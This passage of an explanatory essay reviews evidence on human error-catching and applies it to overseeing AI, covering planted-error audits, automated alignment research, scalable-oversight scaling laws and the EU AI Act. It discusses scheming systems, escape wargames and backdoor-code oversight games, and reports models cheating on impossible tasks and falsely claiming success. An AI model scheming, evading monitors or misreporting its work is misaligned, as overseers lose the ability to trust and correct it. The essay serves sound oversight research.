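| Complete reporting wrongly flagged | 39% | 23% |
| Changed outcomes detected | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged outcomes wrongly flagged | 23% | 2% |

The journals' reviewers may have noticed some gaps without mentioning them, because nobody had asked them to judge each item. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the two procedures but not of the reviewers' ability. The result for changed outcomes is especially relevant to fabrication, because finding a change requires checking the paper against a source, the trial's registration. Beginners told to do this check found far more changes than experts who were free to decide what to check.

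Because of the false alarms, an editor or senior reviewer would have to recheck the flagged items. The checklist also mainly exposes missing information, and someone who invents a trial can invent a complete account of how it assigned its patients.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers by secretly adding known errors to their normal work. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives an estimate of their detection rate, which can then correct a spot check:

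estimated real errors = real errors found / detection rate

Suppose a reviewer examines a random sample of 1,000 items from a collection of 10,000 and finds 6 real errors. The reviewer also catches 15 of 50 planted errors, a detection rate of 30%. The sample therefore probably contained about 20 real errors, which suggests 200 in the whole collection. Without correcting for missed errors, the estimate would be 60. With only 50 planted errors, the detection rate could plausibly be from 19% to 44%, so the sample may have contained between 14 and 31 real errors. That range doesn't account for luck in which real errors the reviewer found.

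The correction fails if the planted errors are easier to catch than the real ones. If they are crude, like the references by "Firstname Lastname", the reviewer might catch 45 of the 50. The estimated detection rate would then be 90%, and the organisation would estimate from the 6 real errors found that the sample contains about 7, instead of 20. It would conclude that its reviewers miss 10% of the real errors, when they miss 70%.

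Fabrications that reviewers missed and a later audit exposed are better models for planted errors than those reviewers caught, which were evidently catchable. A planted error should also be consistent throughout the document. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which reports the tests by Liu and colleagues, describes changing an invented case name everywhere it appeared in a brief. Otherwise, the checker could have found the error by comparing two mentions of the case.

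That test set contained errors in 1,107 of its 4,499 citations, or 25%, which its creators say does not reflect the real rate. Such a high rate makes it easier to compare software but would probably make human reviewers unusually alert, as frequent cancers did for radiologists in the laboratory. Planting errors in only 1% of items avoids much of this problem, but 50 errors then require 5,000 items.

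If the organisation plants errors as an ongoing practice, making reviewers more alert is useful because it may help them catch real errors too. Telling them which planted errors they missed could help further. The organisation must also record every planted error and remove them all before anyone relies on the work.

### Testing whether people understand what they approve

AI developers could test their oversight in the same way, by directing an AI system to sabotage an experiment and seeing whether anyone notices. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions this idea but instead proposes testing whether staff understand the AI-written work they are responsible for.

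Independent auditors would select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a model's training, and study it. They would then summon the people responsible for it, at short notice, to an oral examination of perhaps 90 minutes. Staff would have to explain the design, the code and the results without help from AI. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since there may be no one who can. Each important part would need only one person who understands it. If the team failed, the developer would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would bring wider restrictions.

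The sample size limits what these audits can find. If only 5% of teams would fail, auditors need to check 90 teams at random for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. A pass also shows only that a team understands its work. Its members could clearly explain a mistaken experiment that they still believe was sound.

To find out whether human review is declining, Bodkin and colleagues, who wrote the proposal, examined code changes at 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024 with late 2025 to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and a somewhat smaller share of those that did. For accounts that submit very large numbers of changes, usually with automation, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about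 40% among projects active throughout.

By June 2026, the number of reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the rest. This could happen even if reviewers wrote as many comments as before, since a 183% rise in the amount of code would by itself reduce comments per line to about 35% of their original level. The figures therefore suggest that human attention has not kept up with the code, rather than that reviewers have stopped trying. Better code might also need fewer comments, and open-source projects may differ from the private work of leading AI companies.

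Nobody has tried comprehension audits in practice, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria need refinement. They recommend a pilot without binding penalties at a leading AI company.

### When do repeated checks give a guarantee?

A person who can't follow an AI system's whole argument may still be able to check parts of it. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when such checks justify accepting the conclusion. It builds on interactive proofs, a method from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be dishonest.

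The claim must stay fixed during the review, and each check must have a known chance of exposing it if it is false, whatever the AI replies. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person performs correctly. Let h be the lowest chance that the person does perform it correctly, and g the lowest chance that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer. If these limits are the same for every check and the person accepts only after n passes:

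P(accept a false claim) ≤ [1 − h(1 − q)]ⁿ

P(accept a true claim) ≥ (gh)ⁿ

More checks therefore reduce false acceptance but give a true claim more chances to fail.

Suppose an AI system multiplies two large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a person needs to check the answer. In a known test, the person multiplies both sides of the equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. This takes much less work than repeating the whole multiplication, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, which assumes that people perform each short test correctly about 99% of the time, five tests accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct answer at least 91% of the time. Repeating the whole multiplication once could accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, because the person is more likely to make a mistake in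 the longer calculation.

The method works badly when each check covers only a small part of the claim. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, such as no speaker having two talks at once. If the schedule violates one requirement, a random check has only a 1% chance of selecting it. With an h of 90%, limiting false acceptance to 5% takes 332 random checks. The chance of performing all of them correctly could be close to zero, so the formula no longer guarantees that a correct schedule will pass. Checking all 100 requirements twice would be better, since it takes 200 checks and limits false acceptance to 1%.

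Reviewers can still follow their suspicions, as long as they also make random checks. A conversation without prescribed checks gives no such guarantee. Zhang and colleagues analysed tests in which one AI model questioned another about very hard exam questions. One pair of models accepted 32% of wrong initial answers unchanged but only 25% of right ones. On an easier exam, the same pair accepted 15% of wrong answers and 67% of right ones.

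Nobody has tested whether people can perform the prescribed checks reliably enough. Researchers could plant errors to measure how often people succeed on average, but the guarantee depends on a minimum success rate that holds even when an AI system presents accurate information in a way that makes the check harder.

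## How far does the record of human review carry over to AI?

The record of journals, courts and audits suggests that people who supervise AI mainly by reading its output will approve many serious errors. This inference depends on three premises: the people who supervise AI have the same limits as other reviewers, AI output has the features that make errors hard for such reviewers to catch, and some of the approved errors do harm that nobody can repair in time.

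There is good evidence that people reviewing AI output have the same limits as people reviewing human work. Physicians and radiologists followed wrong advice from AI systems, and most professional testers approved the dangerous command that Anthropic had planted among a coding agent's requests. But this evidence concerns why reviewers miss errors, and how often they miss them may not carry over. An engineer who supervises a coding agent might catch a much larger or smaller share of errors than the BMJ's reviewers did.

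Whether these limits cause reviewers to miss errors in AI output depends on the task. Most AI output is fluent and plentiful, but reviewers can tell that a program is faulty when it crashes, whereas nothing comparable alerts them to a false summary of a court decision.

Most errors can be corrected later. An appeals court can reverse a ruling that cites an invented case, and a journal can retract a paper. The premise that an error can't be corrected is most plausible for a decision to release an AI system that could escape its developers' control. A leading proposal is to have AI do much of the research behind such decisions.

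### When AI does the safety research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute examine what could go wrong with this proposal. In the plan they describe, AI agents and human researchers study how to align the next, more capable system, or make it pursue the goals its developers intend. The agents and researchers then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the new system is scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If the risk looks low enough, developers release the system and use it to help assess its successor.

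Bowkis and colleagues are concerned about an assessment that looks convincing but is wrong because of errors nobody noticed. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and they set aside cases where the research fails and everyone knows it.

They expect such errors in tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can sometimes judge well without clear criteria. For example, they can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to define how they know. It is much harder to judge what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour after release. Developers can't safely release a dangerous system to find out, so they have to rely on indirect measures. Experts can also be wrong together about hard questions for a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light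 travels through a substance called the aether, which does not exist.

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes in AI research may be harder to spot:

1. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are mostly errors they miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal its purpose to the model under test.
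3. Agents that share parameters, training data and training methods tend to make the same mistakes.
4. Agents produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and the connections between results become harder to trace.
5. Solutions for very capable systems may depend on arguments that no human can follow.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. Several studies have measured correlated errors among AI models, and reviewers already leave fewer comments per line of AI-assisted code. The main experiment on approval training, by Wen and colleagues, has serious flaws. The file name example is hypothetical, and the concern about arguments beyond human understanding is a forecast. Bowkis and colleagues ran no experiment and say only that AI research could contain more errors after review than human research does.

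### How correct results can support a wrong conclusion

An assessment can be wrong even if every study it cites is correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. An error in that theory would undermine all ten papers.

Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before the research, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which lowers the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even with the results in hand, there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong. In that case the papers provide no evidence and the chance of scheming is still 50%. The overall chance is then:

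0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

This risk is about fifty times what an assessor would calculate by treating the papers as independent. Another ten papers based on the same theory would lower it only to 5.0%.

An assessor who knows about the shared theory can allow for it, but everyone may miss some connections between studies. New connections can also appear suddenly. If a new system learns to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would leave fewer connections to trace, but if an agent picks the papers, the assessment depends on the agent's judgement of what matters.

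### Can later research repair the mistake?

Science often recovers from poor judgement because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues think this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. Developers can also quickly correct mistakes in research on AI capabilities, since they can run each new model on a benchmark. A wrong safety assessment, however, may lead developers to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

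Agents would therefore have to do these tasks well the first time, and Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them. The first is to use related tasks with checkable answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But checking whether it does would require someone who can judge the new tests.

Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some of the parts will still require judgement, and existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain, correlated answers. Debate, for instance, usually treats a claim as a series of deductions. Some of its clearest successes have been on problems with checkable answers. The gains that Elasky and colleagues found may extend to other tasks, but this is still a hypothesis.

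### The case for optimism

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in his 2022 post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that people only need to build an AI system that can do alignment research well enough to help with the rest, rather than solve alignment once and for all. This goal is more modest, but people still have to judge the system's work, which is the step Bowkis and colleagues doubt. Leike also accepted that success with current systems doesn't guarantee success with more capable ones.

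Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, argues more directly for optimism. Much alignment research consists of experiments that look like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. Carlsmith also expects developers to work hard on evaluation, because the difficulty of evaluating work also slows other valuable kinds of automation. But Carlsmith warns that solutions may come too late, and that some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate.

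Carlsmith's point about experiments narrows the problem, since people can rerun an experiment and inspect its code. It is less reassuring about review itself, because the BMJ's reviewers were evaluating normal science when they missed most of the planted errors. Much of science's good record comes from replication and later use, and with AI those corrections may come too late.

Errors in current AI work are often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They cite developers' tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Even a small spot check would find errors this common. A reviewer who knows the task is impossible will also recognise any claim of success as false. Reviewers would have much more trouble with rare errors on tasks that have no clear answer.

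Researchers could test how large the difference is. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can grade, or giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers for another team to find.

### How AI differs from a human author

Some differences make AI harder to oversee. Many copies of one model can work at once, so a single flaw may appear in all their work, whereas human authors have more varied habits. Overseers may also get no tips, because an AI agent may have no colleague who sees what it does and reports it. Developers can assign another model to watch the agent, but the second model may miss the same things.

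Unlike editors and auditors, people overseeing an AI can run a task again from the same starting point and compare the results. This should expose fabrications that change from one run to the next, but not errors that the model makes every time.

Software can also record every command an agent runs and every file it opens. Wirecard's auditors had to rely on other people's accounts of where the money was, while an overseer with a complete log can look up what the agent did. The log is useful only if the agent can't alter it and a person or program examines it.

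An overseer can question a model repeatedly without fatigue affecting its answers. The overseer can also put the same question in different words to a hundred fresh copies, none of which has access to the others' answers, and look for contradictions, though a consistent answer may still be false.

Finally, developers can reward a model during training for admitting failure, whereas a journal has little control over what an author gains from a false result. But the developers must be able to recognise an honest admission and must check that the model's honesty doesn't depend on expecting a reward, as it largely did in the late version of o3.

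Each of these advantages requires more than reading one finished document. An organisation that only has people read the output gets none of them.

### What happens as the overseen system grows stronger?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often oversight succeeds when the overseen system is more capable than its overseer. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. From the results, they gave each model one score as an overseer (G) and another as an opponent (H), using the Elo system from chess:

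P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An opponent with a 400-point lead should therefore win about 91% of the time. Engels and colleagues then examined how these scores rise with general ability, which they measured by each model's Chatbot Arena Elo.

They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Every stage must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. The table gives their estimates for a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, with the best number of stages.

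| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success | A limit of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% | Only one set-up |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | 51.7% | Assumes debaters don't collude |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | Faults are often obvious to people |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% | Describing an escape is easier than escaping |

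The 51.7% estimate for debate is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. It is much higher than the estimates for the other three games, but players who act at random almost never win those. The estimates generally fall further as the gap widens.

Judges with more general ability did better in debate, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, attackers gained more from ability than overseers did, because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked, not because their working faults were harder to spot.

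The direction of these results is more convincing than the exact figures, which come from lines fitted to the game results. In the code game, even the strongest attackers did not win significantly more than half the time against the weakest overseers, which is hard to reconcile with an oversight success rate of only 10%. Engels and colleagues also instructed the models to deceive, used no human overseers and assumed that the stages were independent.

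Even a small risk adds up if developers have to take it repeatedly. If each new generation of AI brings a 10% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control falls below half after seven generations (0.9⁷ is about 48%).

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the current text, lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system.

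When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Requiring separate confirmation is sensible because reviewers often rely on each other. But national or EU law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the rule disproportionate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. According to the amended law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses in areas such as education and asylum, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical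 standards as one reason for postponing the rules. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded from the available evidence that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. Walter (2023), writing about a draft of the AI Act, proposed using human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in that specific case.

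Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, focus on the clause about automation bias, which requires only that providers enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong advice misled even the trained physicians in the Pakistani trial. The clause also puts the duty on the company that supplies the system, although the causes of the bias include working conditions at the organisation that uses it. Enforcement is difficult too, because to prove that the bias affected a decision, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased person would have decided, which is often impossible.

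*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) raises the related problem that a regulator can't easily verify whether a person can really override a system. It cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. Because that is a share of errors rather than of all diagnoses, it doesn't show how often the bias misled clinicians.

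Article 14 can reasonably be defended on the grounds that it requires effective oversight, so merely having a person approve each decision is not enough, as *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) explains. On that reading, a system whose errors people can't catch does not comply, so Article 14 requires the ability to catch errors instead of assuming it. But it is hard to decide how much oversight counts as effective. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. A provider could measure all three by planting errors in a trial, but Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch.

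### Which findings apply to AI?

| Finding about human review | When it applies to AI | Tested on AI? |
|---|---|---|
| People miss rare errors | Serious errors are rare and people look for them by eye | Partly: testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but nobody varied how rare they were |
| Fluent text seems true | Right and wrong outputs read equally well | Partly: visible features barely separated them in small models |
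| People defer to machines | They see the advice before forming a view | Yes: wrong advice misled physicians and radiologists |
| The errors that remain are those reviewers miss | Training rewards approval and raters can't check the answer | Yes, in one disputed experiment |
| A second checker can add little | Both checkers miss the same items | Yes: nine AI judges were worth about two |
| Opponents expose falsehoods | The critic outperforms the judge, and the judge checks its claims | Yes: Elasky and colleagues saw gains in three of five pairings |
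| Tips expose many frauds | Someone else sees what the AI system does and can report it | No |
| Later work corrects mistakes | Failures are visible and leave time for repair | Not for systems that could escape control |
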